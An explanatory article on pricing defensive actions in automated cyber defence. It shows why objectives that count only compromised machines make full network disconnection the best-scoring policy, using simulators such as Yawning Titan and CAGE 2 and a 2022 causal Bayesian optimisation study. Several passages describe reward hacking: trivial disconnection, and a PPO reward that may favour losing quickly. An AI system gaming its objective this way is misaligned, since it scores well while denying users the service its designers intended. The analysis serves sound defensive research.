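# Pricing defensive actions in automated cyber defence, and why unpriced objectives favour disconnecting the network

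## Defending a network as a series of interventions

Automated cyber defence uses software to detect intrusions into a computer network and act against them with little or no human help. Security teams have long relied on rules, written by human experts, that specify which events should raise an alarm. Le and Stadler (2025), in *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model*, point out that such rules become hard and slow to maintain as networks grow and change. Many researchers have therefore turned to optimisation. They write an objective function, which assigns a number to each course of events, and a program searches for the behaviour with the best number.

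An intervention is an action by which the defender changes the network, such as wiping and rebuilding a machine or cutting its connections. Either of these may interrupt the people and programs that depend on the machine. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) describes the goal of network defence as minimising the disruption an adversary causes while normal operations continue for legitimate users. An objective function can include both aims or only one.

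### One attack, step by step

An office network with four machines is enough to show the problem. A laptop, a desktop and a billing server each link only to a file server. The laptop's owner opens email from outside, so the laptop is the entry node, where an attacker can get in.

The rules can follow Yawning Titan, a simulator that Andrew, Spillard and colleagues (2022), in *Developing Optimal Causal Cyber-Defence Agents via Cyber Security Simulation*, introduced. Time moves in steps. At each step the attacker takes one action, and then the defender takes one. The attacker may strike at an entry node or at any machine next to one that it already controls. Its chance of success depends on its skill $s$ and on the machine's vulnerability $v$, which both lie between 0 and 1:

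$$\text{chance of success (per cent)} = \frac{100\, s^2}{s + (1 - v)}$$

An attacker with a skill of 0.25 has a 25% chance against a fully vulnerable machine, so it needs four attempts on average. At half that vulnerability, the chance drops to about 8%, and the average rises to about twelve attempts. At zero vulnerability the chance is still 5%, so hardening a machine delays this attacker but never stops it permanently.

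If the attacker compromises the laptop at step 4, it can then reach the file server. The defender can scan, which may reveal the intruder but leaves it in place for another step. It can restore the laptop to a clean state, which removes the attacker's foothold but perhaps loses the owner an hour's work. Since the laptop is still an entry node, the attacker can try it again straight away. The defender can also isolate the laptop, cutting its connections so that no attack can reach or leave it. This traps the intruder there, but the owner can no longer open files on the server. Andrew and colleagues had isolated machines reconnect automatically after five steps. Without such a rule, the defender must spend an action on reconnecting them. A decoy, which is a fake machine on the link between the laptop and the file server, can slow the attacker down and reveal its presence. The defender can also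 wait, which interrupts nobody but lets the attack continue.

If the defender waits and the attacker compromises the file server too, the same choices become more disruptive. Isolating the server cuts off everyone, not just the laptop's user, because every machine in this office reaches the others through it.

### States, policies and scores

The state is everything about the network that affects what happens next: which machines the attacker holds, which ones the defender has isolated, and how vulnerable each machine is. If each of the four machines is either clean or compromised, and either connected or isolated, the network has 256 possible states before counting differences in vulnerability. An action is anything the defender can choose to do at one step. Restoring a machine, isolating it and placing a decoy are interventions, whereas scanning and waiting are actions that leave the network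 unchanged. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each situation, for example "restore any machine on which a scan finds the attacker, and otherwise scan".

The optimiser compares policies using the objective function. A simple one counts the compromised machines at the end of each step and adds up the counts. If the attacker holds only the laptop for two steps and then both the laptop and the file server for three, the total is 1 + 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 8. The optimiser looks for a policy that makes this total small. In much of the literature, the optimiser instead maximises a reward, which is this total with its sign reversed, so the same run has a reward of −8.

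Events far in the future may count for less. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 multiplies the reward once for every step of delay, so that the total becomes

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the total penalty for the run above is about 6.3 instead of 8. *Defending the unknown* (Acuto, Maskell and D., 2023) explains that the defender considers only its first reward at $\gamma = 0$ and all future rewards at $\gamma = 1$. A low discount factor favours waiting, because the interruption from an intervention usually comes at once, while the benefit (an attack that spreads no further) arrives over later steps.

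Hicks and colleagues call a problem with these parts by its standard name, a Markov decision process, in which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. Real defenders rarely know the current state, so Yawning Titan records both whether the attacker controls each machine and whether the defender knows. A defender that can observe only part of the state must work from a belief, a probability for each possible state, and revise it as alarms come in. Suppose it believes there is a 10% chance that the attacker controls the file server, and an alarm sounds for 80% of compromised machines and 5% of clean ones. After an alarm, the chance rises to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.045), or 64%. If the defender then isolates the server, there is still a 36% chance that it has taken a healthy server away from the whole office.

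Dividing time into steps introduces a scoring error. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) gives an example in which the attacker takes a third machine and the defender restores one before the step ends. The usual score records two compromised machines, although the attacker had held three. The paper corrects this by recording the larger of the counts before and after the defender acts.

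### How an optimiser looks for good actions

Reinforcement learning finds a policy by trial and error. The program plays through an attack, collects its rewards, adjusts the policy to make actions that led to high total rewards more likely, then resets the network and starts again. The most common algorithm in this field, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), limits the size of each adjustment, which keeps training stable. Bates and colleagues trained PPO for half a million steps on a network of two machines and for 2.5 million on one of fifty. A working network could not withstand that many mistakes, so training takes place in a simulator.

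Bayesian optimisation suits problems in which each trial takes a lot of time or computation. It treats the objective as a black box that takes in settings and returns a score. It fits a Gaussian process to the trials so far, which is a statistical model that gives a predicted score and a margin of uncertainty for every untried combination of settings. A formula called the acquisition function uses those predictions to pick the most useful combination to try next, and the result updates the model. Andrew and colleagues applied the method to two settings, the probability that the defender restores a node and the probability that it isolates one, and allowed 50 trials. So few trials can suffice partly because the search covers two numbers rather than a separate response to every state.

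Andrew and colleagues also used versions of this method that draw on a causal model, which consists of a diagram of which quantities influence which and a function that computes each quantity from its causes. Intervening on a variable, written $do(X = x)$, means setting its value from outside the model, regardless of its usual causes. This differs from observing that $X = x$. In an office's logs, restorations and break-ins go together because staff restore machines when they find an intruder. An analysis based only on this correlation could wrongly suggest that restoring machines attracts attackers. Setting the restoration rate by hand removes the influence of break-ins on restorations, leaving only the effect of restoring. The defender can set some variables directly, such as its probability of isolating a node, but can change others, such as the number of machines still open to attack,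 only indirectly. *Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using Causal Modeling and Tree Search* (2024) makes related use of a causal model in a method that discards unpromising branches from a tree of possible futures.

### Yawning Titan and CAGE 2

Most experiments on this subject run in one of two simulators. The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) released the public version of the first, *YAWNING TITAN*, in July 2022. It is deliberately abstract. A network is a set of nodes and links, and each node is a machine with no operating system or software, only a few attributes such as its vulnerability and whether it is isolated. The user chooses the network's size and the rules. Andrew and colleagues defended ten nodes for 25 steps, Bates and colleagues used networks of 2 to 50 nodes, and Acuto and colleagues used 18 to 100. A scenario can also include a high-value target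 whose compromise can end the game.

CAGE 2, the second challenge of the Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation, is a fixed scenario that Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group opened to competitors in April 2022. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes its network, which supports a factory. One subnet holds five user machines. Another holds three enterprise servers and the defender's host, and the last holds three operational hosts and the operational server that keeps the factory's network working. The attacker begins with full control of one user machine, and the defender can never evict it from there. It advances by discovering machines, probing their services, exploiting a weakness and raising its privileges, and it repeats these steps until it can disrupt the operational server. One scripted attacker, B-line, knows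 the network beforehand and takes the shortest route, while another, Meander, explores each subnet in turn. Episodes last 30, 50 or 100 steps.

The defender chooses from 145 actions. Eleven kinds of action each target one of the 13 hosts, which makes 143, and the other two actions are monitoring the whole network and doing nothing. Dstl's reference documentation for Yawning Titan, *yawning_titan.envs.generic.core.blue_action_set*, lists the actions available there. The two sets of actions compare as follows.

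| Purpose | Yawning Titan | CAGE 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Look for the attacker | Scan all nodes | Monitor the network; analyse one host |
| Clean a machine | Make safe; restore | Remove (fails if the attacker has full control); restore |
| Cut a machine off | Isolate; reconnect later | None |
| Deceive | Fake node on a link | Decoy service on a host |
| Harden | Reduce vulnerability | None |
| Wait | Do nothing | Sleep |

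CAGE 2 has no isolation action, which limits what it can show. No policy in it can disconnect the network, however much the objective might favour that, and the most disruptive thing a defender can do is restore machines repeatedly. *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (2025) criticises the simulator more generally for lacking the range of actions open to human defenders. Yawning Titan does offer isolation, but an experimenter can switch it off, as Bates and colleagues did when they allowed only scanning, restoring and, in some runs, decoys.

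CAGE 2 runs on CybORG, a research platform that pairs a simulator with an emulator made of real virtual machines. To test how well behaviour carries over from the simulator to the emulator, Standen, Lucas and colleagues (2021, *CybORG*) trained 21 attacking agents in a simulated three-host scenario and ran each ten times on the virtual machines. The agents succeeded in 139 of the 210 runs, and four of them never succeeded. *CybORG++* (2024) lists several CAGE 2 defender actions that did not work as intended, including one decoy that the program treated as another. Bates and colleagues used a corrected version, MiniCAGE. Published accounts also disagree about the order of play. Bates and colleagues say the attacker moves first, while Le and Stadler, who studied the source code, say the defender does. Small differences between published scores therefore deserve some caution.

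### Operating cost and price

When the defender wipes the billing server in the four-machine office, invoices stop until the machine is back. That loss is the operating cost of the intervention, and it occurs whether or not the objective includes it. The price is the penalty that the objective assigns to the intervention. A designer chooses the price and may set it too low, too high or not at all.

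*Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) notes that restoring a host in CAGE 2 means wiping it and reinstalling it from an image, which significantly disrupts the network. The objective deducts one point for restoring any host, even though in a real factory, rebuilding the operational server would presumably cause far more disruption than rebuilding one user's machine.

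A simulator can also fail to show how defensive actions disrupt operations. Hicks and colleagues recommend simulating ordinary users alongside the attacker, because a defender trained without them may learn to stop attacks in ways that badly disrupt normal traffic. If nobody in the simulation is trying to send an invoice, an isolated billing server looks much like a safe one. The objective must also count the disruption to these users, or the optimiser will not respond to it.

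An objective that counts only compromised machines assigns every intervention a cost of zero, even though interventions still have operating costs. Andrew and colleagues put costs on restoring and isolating nodes to avoid trivial solutions, such as disconnecting every node. These policies score well only because the objective omits the damage they do. Under what conditions does disconnection become the best-scoring policy when the objective omits operating costs?

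## Why an objective that counts only compromises favours disconnection

Disconnecting every machine scores at least as well as any other policy when three premises hold:

1. The objective counts compromised machines and nothing else.
2. Isolating a machine never raises the expected number of compromises, and sometimes lowers it.
3. Isolating a machine uses up nothing that the objective counts.

To see why, let $L(S)$ be the expected number of compromises when the defender isolates the set of machines $S$. Start from any choice that leaves some machines connected, and isolate those machines one at a time. Since isolating never raises the expected number of compromises, $L$ never rises along the way. The last step isolates the whole network, $N$, so

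$$L(N) \le L(S) \quad \text{for every } S.$$

The objective contains only $L$, with no penalty for isolating machines, so no policy can score better than full disconnection. This holds for any attacker, network layout or optimisation method. Using a stronger optimiser only makes it more likely that the optimiser will find full disconnection.

The conclusion is an old joke in computer security. *Of worms, viruses and Core War*, Dewdney's March 1989 column in *Scientific American*, has an epigraph credited to the computer scientist Eugene Spafford: "The only truly secure system is one that is powered off". Spafford added a block of concrete, a lead-lined room and armed guards, and said that he would still have doubts. The joke works because people know that a computer exists to be used, but an optimiser takes this into account only if its objective includes the value of keeping the computer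 in use.

### When disconnection is the only best policy

The inequality allows ties. If the attacker has not yet entered the four-machine office, isolating the laptop, its only entry node, reduces the expected number of compromises to zero, and so does isolating all four machines. The first policy leaves the desktop and the billing server working, while the second closes the office, but an objective that counts only compromises gives them the same score. The optimiser may return either one, depending on something as arbitrary as the order in which it tries them. Even a tiny price would break the tie. At 0.01 per isolation, isolating the laptop adds 0.01 to the score and isolating all four machines adds 0.04.

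No other policy does as well as full disconnection if every machine would face some risk of compromise even as the only one still connected. Any other policy leaves at least one machine connected, and so at risk. This condition holds in an office where every machine receives email from outside. It fails in an office with a single entry node, because attackers cannot reach the other machines once that node is disconnected.

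A policy can do a lot of damage without coming close to full disconnection. *Security Decisions for Cyber-Physical Systems based on Solving Critical Node Problems* (2024) tested an algorithm that chooses which devices to remove from a network, within a budget, to protect the vulnerable ones. The algorithm ignores the network's health as long as any vulnerable devices remain. On one network, it brought the vulnerability score to zero by removing 22 devices, about three quarters of the number attacked. On the real-world data, however, the network's health score dropped significantly.

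Restoring machines can also score the same as isolating them. Suppose the office laptop is fully vulnerable, the attacker has a skill of 0.25, and the defender sees every break-in at once. The attacker takes the laptop in a quarter of all steps, and the defender wipes it before the step ends. The count at the end of each step is always zero, as it would be if the laptop were isolated, although the owner loses the machine once every four steps on average. The correction by Bates and colleagues, which records the highest count within each step, breaks this tie. Endless restoration now adds an average of 0.25 to the count per step, while isolating the laptop before the first attack still adds nothing. Counting compromises more accurately therefore favours isolation even more, unless the objective also counts the lost service.

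### Objectives that count only compromises, and some that do not

Several published objectives meet the first premise. In *Entity-based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2024), the reward at each step is the share of the $N$ nodes that the attacker does not control:

$$R_t = \frac{N - N_t^c}{N}$$

where $N_t^c$ is the number of compromised nodes. The most that a defender can earn in an episode of 100 steps is 100, and a network of clean machines with every connection cut would earn all of it. The same is true of the sparse reward in Bates and colleagues' experiments that pays one point whenever no node is compromised. Their defenders could not isolate anything, so those experiments are no test of whether an optimiser would choose to.

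In *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents*, Kunz, Fisher and colleagues (2023) used a Microsoft simulator in which the attacker earns points for taking over a network of ten nodes. The defender's reward was the negative of the attacker's latest reward, so its best possible score was zero. The defender could wipe machines, block or unblock traffic, and stop or restart services. With that reward alone, it could get a perfect score by crippling the network so badly that the attacker could not attack it. The researchers therefore required the defender to keep 60% of the network available. If it failed, it lost the game and received a 5,000-point penalty.

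A defender that chose its actions at random broke this limit after 140 steps on average, out of a possible 2,000. Defenders trained by reinforcement learning needed at least 300,000 training steps before they consistently stayed within it. These lockdowns were accidents of trial and error. They show that a defender with such actions can shut down much of a network without any incentive to do so, but they are not evidence of an optimiser seeking disconnection.

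The same experiments produced a misleadingly good score. When Kunz and colleagues trained an attacker and a defender together, the defender kept breaking the limit, which ended the episode before the attacker had got far. After training, the attacker earned only 6 points against this defender, which made the defence look nearly perfect. But the attacker had never learned to attack, so it also earned only 6 points against a network with no defender. In a second version, breaking the limit still cost points but no longer ended the episode. The attacker then earned 96 points against the defender and about 310 without one.

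The argument does not apply to objectives that count service directly. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence*, Han, Hubczenko and colleagues (2019) trained defenders on a network of 100 nodes that depended on one critical server. The reward fell with each newly compromised node and with the share of nodes that could no longer reach the server. There was no separate penalty for isolating a node, but isolating every node would have scored badly. Against an attacker who could see about a third of the network, the best policy isolated four nodes and preserved 92 of the 100. Against an attacker who could see half, it isolated five and preserved 82.

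In *Learning Intrusion Prevention Policies through Optimal Stopping* (2021), the defender's only intervention is to block all outside access to the network's gateway. The objective rewards both serving clients and keeping attackers out, so the best policy is to keep the gateway open until an attacker enters. If the objective rewarded only keeping attackers out, the best policy would be to block the gateway at the first step, before any attack had begun.

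### When isolating a machine does not make the network safer

Only restoring a machine removes the attacker, so an isolated machine may still be infected. If the attacker already controls the laptop, isolating it leaves the number of compromises at one. The second premise still holds, because isolation has not raised that number. But the best policy is now to restore the infected machines and then isolate everything, because infected machines that are only isolated would be counted permanently.

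Isolating a machine can raise the expected number of compromises by pushing attacks onto weaker machines. Suppose an attacker with a skill of 0.25 makes one attempt per step, picking at random between two machines it can reach. Attempts succeed 5% of the time against the first machine, which has zero vulnerability, and 25% of the time against the second, which is fully vulnerable. The average chance of a compromise is 15% per step. If the defender isolates the first machine, every attempt goes to the second and the chance rises to 25%.

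The conclusion still holds because isolating both machines brings the chance to zero. The argument therefore requires only that no other policy leads to fewer expected compromises than isolating everything, even if some individual isolations don't help. This condition fails when isolated machines remain open to attack, for example through an infected USB stick, and isolation also blocks the software updates that would protect them. That cannot happen in Han and colleagues' simulation, which treats isolating and patching a node as a single action.

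Some simulators include a different safeguard against trivial policies. In CAGE 2, the attacker has a permanent foothold on one machine, which *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains is there for this purpose. Without it, the defender could end the attack by restoring that machine at the start. If CAGE 2 offered isolation, though, the foothold would not make disconnection any less attractive. The attacker would hold that machine under every policy, which would add the same penalty to every score and leave the ranking of policies unchanged.

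### When each action takes up a turn

Isolating a machine can delay a more useful action, even if the objective assigns isolation no price. With one action per step, as in Yawning Titan, the defender cannot isolate one machine and restore another in the same step. Suppose the attacker is trapped on an isolated machine, while a clean machine faces a 2% risk of compromise at each of the 25 remaining steps. Delaying the restoration by one step adds one to the total count. Leaving the clean machine connected for one more step adds at most 0.5 on average, because there is a 2% chance of a compromise that lasts up to 25 steps. The defender should therefore restore the compromised machine first. It can isolate the clean one at the next step, when no restoration is waiting.

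A limit on turns therefore usually delays disconnection without preventing it. It can prevent disconnection if attacks come so quickly that the defender never has a spare turn, or if machines reconnect faster than the defender can isolate them. Andrew and colleagues had isolated nodes reconnect after five steps, so a defender with one action per step could keep only about five of their ten nodes isolated at once. The defender in *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense* (2024) also takes one action per step but can apply it to a whole set of nodes or links, so an isolation action could disconnect the network in a single turn. In that study, every action carries a penalty based on its effect on availability.

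Spare turns seem to be common in practice. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) tested automated defenders on 37 virtual machines, with programs that imitated office workers and an automated attacker. Every 30 seconds, if the records had changed, the defender could shut down a machine, block its traffic to other parts of the network, or wait. Three defenders chose to wait between 85% and 94% of the time. A penalty for lost availability, rather than a shortage of turns, discouraged them from disconnecting more of the network.

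### Ten machines, with and without operating costs

A small example shows how much difference that charge makes. A defender must decide once, before an attack, which of ten machines to isolate. Each compromise causes a loss of 100, and isolating a machine prevents its compromise completely. Eight machines have a 2% risk and two have a 30% risk. An objective that counts only compromises looks at the expected loss:

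- If the defender isolates none, the loss is $100 \times (8 \times 0.02 + 2 \times 0.30) = 76$.
- If it isolates the risky two, the loss is $100 \times 8 \times 0.02 = 16$.
- If it isolates all ten, the loss is 0.

Full disconnection gets the best score. Now suppose that isolating a machine has an operating cost of 5, and that the objective includes a price of 5 for doing so.

| Machines isolated | Loss from compromises | Cost of isolation | Total |
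|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 0 | 76 |
| The risky two | 16 | 10 | 26 |
| All ten | 0 | 50 | 50 |

The best policy is now to isolate only the two risky machines. Isolating each of them costs 5 and prevents an expected loss of 30. Isolating a safer machine also costs 5 but prevents an expected loss of only 2, so it wastes 3. Isolating all eight safer machines as well therefore raises the total from 26 to 50.

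The general rule follows from looking at one machine at a time. A connected machine with a risk of $p$ adds $pL$ to the total, where $L$ is the loss from a compromise. An isolated one adds the price, $c$. The defender should isolate the machine when $pL$ is greater than $c$, which means when

$$p > \frac{c}{L}.$$

The threshold here is 5/100, or 5%. If the price is zero, the threshold is also zero, and the optimiser isolates every machine that faces any risk.

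Any price between 2 and 30 would lead the optimiser to isolate the same two machines, so the price does not have to be exact. Below 2 it would isolate all ten, and above 30 it would isolate none.

### Applying the threshold to real networks

If isolation reduces the risk from $p$ to $q$ without eliminating it, the defender should isolate when the reduction exceeds the threshold, that is, when $p - q > c/L$. In this example, a machine whose risk would fall from 30% to 27% would stay connected, because the three-point reduction is below the threshold.

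The rule also has to account for the machines an attacker could reach next. Suppose the office laptop has a 30% risk, and an attacker who takes it has a 50% chance of then taking the file server. Isolating the laptop prevents an expected loss of 30 on the laptop and 15 on the server. The laptop's threshold falls from 5% to about 3.3%, because each break-in there now causes an average loss of 150. If the defender has already isolated the server, the threshold returns to 5%. Because the threshold for one machine depends on whether another is isolated, the defender has to compare combinations of isolated machines rather than decide about each one separately.

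The penalty for a defensive action can differ between machines and over time. In *FOE-Dreamer* (2026), the reward penalises the defender for isolating a machine on which users have active sessions. That penalty would not apply to a machine with nobody logged on, so a small risk would be enough to justify isolating it. This makes sense for an idle laptop at night, but less so for a server that runs unattended jobs.

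*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested confidence thresholds in a simulated response to 73 attack cases from a two-day run. A language model judged whether each alert was malicious and gave its confidence. Under one policy, the system isolated the user or machine whenever the confidence was at least 0.8. It isolated 16 users or machines a day, 2 of them innocent, including an engineer in the middle of an incident. With a threshold of 0.95, it isolated 14 a day, 1.3 of them innocent.

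The stricter threshold avoided 0.7 wrongful isolations a day but gave up 1.3 correct ones. About 65% of the isolations it dropped were correct, well below the model's stated confidence of at least 0.8. A threshold on stated confidence is therefore not the same as a threshold on the real probability. If the only alternative were to do nothing, dropping these isolations would make sense only if each one cost more than about 65% of the loss from an attack. The 65% figure is very rough because it comes from only about four isolations over the two days.

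However, uncertain alerts went to a human, so the alternative to isolating was sometimes human review rather than doing nothing. People who reviewed every alert contained 32 attacks, with a median time of 28.7 minutes. The policy with the 0.8 threshold contained only 17, with a median of 8.9 minutes, partly because the model wrongly closed some real attacks as harmless. When a person will review the alert soon, isolating at once prevents only the damage the attacker would do before then, which justifies a higher threshold than the simple rule gives.

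### Trivial and justified disconnection

Suppose that all ten machines in the example have a 20% risk. Each machine then adds an expected loss of 20 if it stays connected, or an operating cost of 5 if it is isolated. Isolating all ten reduces the total from 200 to 50, so full disconnection is the best policy even when the objective counts the operating cost. Andrew and colleagues also noted that disconnecting every node is sometimes the best option in a hostile environment.

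An objective that counts only compromises recommends full disconnection in both versions of the example. That recommendation is right when every machine has a 20% risk and wrong when eight of them have a 2% risk. Disconnection scores zero in both cases, so neither the recommendation nor the score shows whether it is trivial. Finding out requires adding the missing operating costs and comparing disconnection with the alternatives again. It is trivial if another policy then does better, and justified otherwise.

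The answer also depends on whether the defender can isolate individual machines. In the original example it can, and isolating only the two risky machines costs 26, compared with 50 for isolating everything. If the defender could only disconnect the whole network or leave it all connected, those options would cost 50 and 76. Disconnecting the network would then be justified, since the average risk of 7.6% is above the threshold of 5%.

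Hicks and colleagues use the term reward hacking for policies that maximise the reward without providing a valid defence. Trivial disconnection fits this description, but a program can also stop an activity because it has learned badly. Kunz and colleagues trained one attacker with a penalty of one point for every invalid action. Many attempts to connect to another machine were invalid, so the attacker stopped trying to connect, never moved through the network and scored 0. An otherwise similar attacker trained without the penalty scored 283. The penalised attacker had missed the rewards that successful connections would have brought, so its policy was not the best available to it, whereas a defender that disconnects everything under an unpriced objective has found the best policy for that objective.

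In Nyberg and colleagues' experiment, the ranking of real policies changed with the objective. At each step, a compromised machine added 2 to 10 points of attack cost, depending on how much its confidentiality and integrity mattered. A machine that the defender had shut down added 1 to 5 points for lost availability, and one whose traffic was blocked added half as much. The table gives average costs over two hours with simulated office workers present. The exploratory attacker roamed widely, while the guided one took the fastest route to the payroll machine.

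| Defender | Exploratory: attack cost | Exploratory: total | Guided: attack cost | Guided: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 10,875 | 10,875 | 2,883 | 2,883 |
| Acts on every alert | 2,050 | 12,157 | 1,479 | 9,525 |
| Trained without false alarms | 1,815 | 14,270 | 1,435 | 13,205 |
| Trained with false alarms | 3,032 | 8,597 | 1,655 | 5,812 |
| People | 1,806 | 2,875 | 2,141 | 2,956 |

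Among the automated defenders, the one trained without false alarms had the lowest attack cost and the highest total cost against both attackers. The same was true in tests without office workers. Comparing the automated defenders only on the harm from attacks would therefore have favoured the most disruptive one. Against the guided attacker, which took few valuable machines, every automated defender that acted did worse than one that did nothing, although this result depends on whether the availability charges were set at the right level.

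All the trained defenders learned from an objective that included these charges, so the experiment does not show what an optimiser would learn without them. Much of the disruption came from false alarms set off by the office workers' ordinary activity. The five people who did the same task, all experienced in analysing security logs, were much better at ignoring those alarms. Their interventions incurred about 1,100 points in charges against the exploratory attacker and 800 against the guided one, compared with between 4,200 and 12,500 for the automated defenders that acted.

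## The 2022 causal-defence study and its two kinds of cost

In a 2022 workshop paper, Andrew and colleagues argued that a defender's model must include the cost of acting, or the optimiser may settle on disconnecting every node. Their aim was to find out whether a causal model could help a defender find good actions in few trials, not to test that claim. The paper therefore involves both the cost of a defensive action to the network and the cost to the optimiser of trying one out. They describe both as the cost of intervention, which makes them easy to confuse.

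### What the objective counts

The model describes each step of an attack with seven variables.

| Variable | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $P$ | Probability that the defender restores a node |
| $I$ | Probability that the defender isolates a node |
| $S$ | Attack surface: the number of nodes that are connected and not compromised |
| $H$ | Likelihood of further compromise: the total vulnerability of the connected neighbours of compromised nodes |
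| $C$ | Cost of the nodes that the attacker holds |
| $A$ | Cost of the defender's action |
| $T$ | Total cost |

The optimiser chooses $P$ and $I$ and tries to make $T$ small. Three equations determine the total at step $t$:

$$C_t = \Big(\sum_{n \in K_t} \Gamma_c\Big)^{1.5}$$

$$A_t = \begin{cases} \Gamma_{\text{RES}} & \text{if the defender restores a node} \\ \Gamma_{\text{ISO}} & \text{if the defender isolates a node} \end{cases}$$

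$$T_t = C_t + A_t$$

Here $K_t$ is the set of compromised nodes and $\Gamma_c$ is the cost of one compromised node, the same for every node. $\Gamma_{\text{RES}}$ and $\Gamma_{\text{ISO}}$ are fixed fees for restoring and isolating. Andrew and colleagues call $A$ an operating cost, but they chose the fees for the objective, so the fees are prices in the sense used here.

### How the exponent raises the cost of each further compromise

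Each compromised node adds the same amount to the sum, but because the sum is raised to the power 1.5, each additional node increases the total cost by more than the one before. If $\Gamma_c = 1$, the costs are as follows.

| Compromised nodes | $C$ | Added by the latest node |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.83 | 1.83 |
| 3 | 5.20 | 2.37 |
| 4 | 8.00 | 2.80 |
| 5 | 11.18 | 3.18 |
| 10 | 31.62 | 4.62 |

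The fees do not rise in the same way, so intervening becomes more worthwhile as an attack spreads. Suppose the fee for restoring a node is 3. When the attacker holds five nodes, restoring one saves 3.18 in a single step, which covers the fee. When the attacker holds four, it saves only 2.80, so preventing losses in later steps has to make up the difference.

The exponent also makes the average cost higher when the size of an outbreak is uncertain. If the attacker is certain to hold four nodes, the cost is 8. If the attacker is equally likely to hold none or eight, the average number is still four, but the average cost is 11.3. The objective therefore favours policies that prevent large outbreaks, and isolation is one way to do that.

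The exponent had helped a reinforcement learning agent converge in a similar environment, and Andrew and colleagues kept it for consistency, not for a security reason.

The choice of unit also matters when the formula is reused with real money, because the exponent applies to $C$ but not to $A$. Suppose a compromised node and an isolation each cost £1,000. Measured in thousands of pounds, both $C$ and $A$ are 1. Measured in pounds, $C$ is $1{,}000^{1.5}$, or about 31,600, while $A$ is 1,000. Switching from thousands of pounds to pounds therefore makes isolation look about 32 times cheaper relative to a compromise.

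### The experiment

The experiment used a ten-node network in Yawning Titan. Andrew and colleagues picked one node at random as the attacker's entry point and chose a high-value target from the nodes furthest from it. The attacker had a skill of 25% and attacked a random node within its reach. Each run lasted 25 steps or until the attacker took the high-value target.

They collected data from ten identical copies of this network. Each copy had a defender with its own fixed probabilities of restoring and isolating, drawn at random from a bell curve centred on 0.5. They then used Gaussian processes to estimate from these data how each variable depended on the others. They also used the fitted model to calculate the best achievable total, and judged the optimisers against it. Because the defenders had middling probabilities, the data probably contained little evidence about extreme policies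 such as isolating a node at every step.

They then compared three optimisers, with 50 trials each:

- Plain Bayesian optimisation uses no causal diagram and changes every setting in each trial.
- Causal Bayesian optimisation, which Aglietti, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Bayesian Optimization*, introduced, uses a causal diagram to work out which settings are worth changing. It also estimates the effects of interventions from existing records before trying any.
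- Dynamic causal Bayesian optimisation, from Aglietti, González and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic Causal Bayesian Optimization*, does the same for systems that change over time. It uses the best results from earlier steps to predict what will work at the current one.

Each optimiser could set $P$ and $I$ anywhere between 0 and 1, and tried to minimise $T$ at each of the last three steps. Over five replicates, both causal methods converged more consistently and efficiently than plain Bayesian optimisation. The static causal method was generally the fastest, while the dynamic one varied. Andrew and colleagues concluded that the causal links within each time step had helped a lot on this network, but the links between time steps had helped very little.

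Five replicates on one small network are limited evidence for the causal methods, and earlier work suggests that their advantage depends on the problem. In 2021, Aglietti and colleagues tested the optimisers and scored them from 0 to 1, with higher scores for better and faster solutions. On a stable system with a chain of causes, the dynamic method scored 0.88, the static one 0.70 and plain Bayesian optimisation 0.54. When the settings did not affect one another and each affected the target directly, the methods scored 0.48, 0.47 and 0.50 respectively.

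Andrew and colleagues also trained a PPO agent in the same environment, with a reward of $-T$ at each step. It took significantly longer than the Bayesian methods, its results varied considerably, and its best policy was far from the optimum. They described this comparison as inconclusive. The agent's task also differed somewhat, because it was scored on the total reward over the whole run rather than the cost at the last three steps.

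The PPO reward may also have had a loophole. Every step brings a penalty, and a run ends when the attacker takes the high-value target. If $T$ averages 10 per step, a defender that loses the target after 10 steps scores −100, while one that survives all 25 scores −250. Unless there was an extra penalty for losing the target, which Andrew and colleagues do not mention, the reward favoured a quick defeat. Losing quickly would then be another trivial solution, and the penalties for restoring and isolating would not prevent it.

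### What the experiment does not show about pricing

Andrew and colleagues set different costs for restoring and isolating, but they do not report the values, a run with both costs at zero, or the probabilities of restoring and isolating that the optimisers finally chose. Their results therefore do not show whether the costs changed the defender's behaviour. Their remark about disconnecting every node explains why they included the costs, but its support comes from the general argument that disconnection cannot lose when interventions have no cost, not from their experiment.

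Even with no fees, this defender could not have disconnected the whole network. Isolated nodes reconnect after five steps, and the defender takes only one action per step, so it can keep at most five of the ten nodes isolated at once. A defender that alternates between isolating and restoring nodes has only two or three isolated at a time.

The closest thing to a trivial solution would be to isolate a node at every step, which would keep half the network offline. A more selective defender could shut the attacker out with one action every five steps, by isolating the entry node before the attack begins and again each time it reconnects. However, the optimiser controlled only the probability of isolating a node, and Andrew and colleagues do not explain how the defender chose which one. If it picked at random from the connected nodes, isolating at every step would keep the entry node offline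 only about half the time.

The objective would also undercount the damage from such a policy, because isolating a healthy node adds only its fee, however many people need the node. Isolating a busy file server for five steps costs the same as isolating an idle laptop for as long. The defender incurs the fee again when the node reconnects, so the total does rise with time offline, but whether to charge once or at every step is a separate design choice. The model's attack surface, $S$, could help to measure lost service because it counts the nodes that are both clean and connected, and so still able to do useful work, but it does not appear in $T$.

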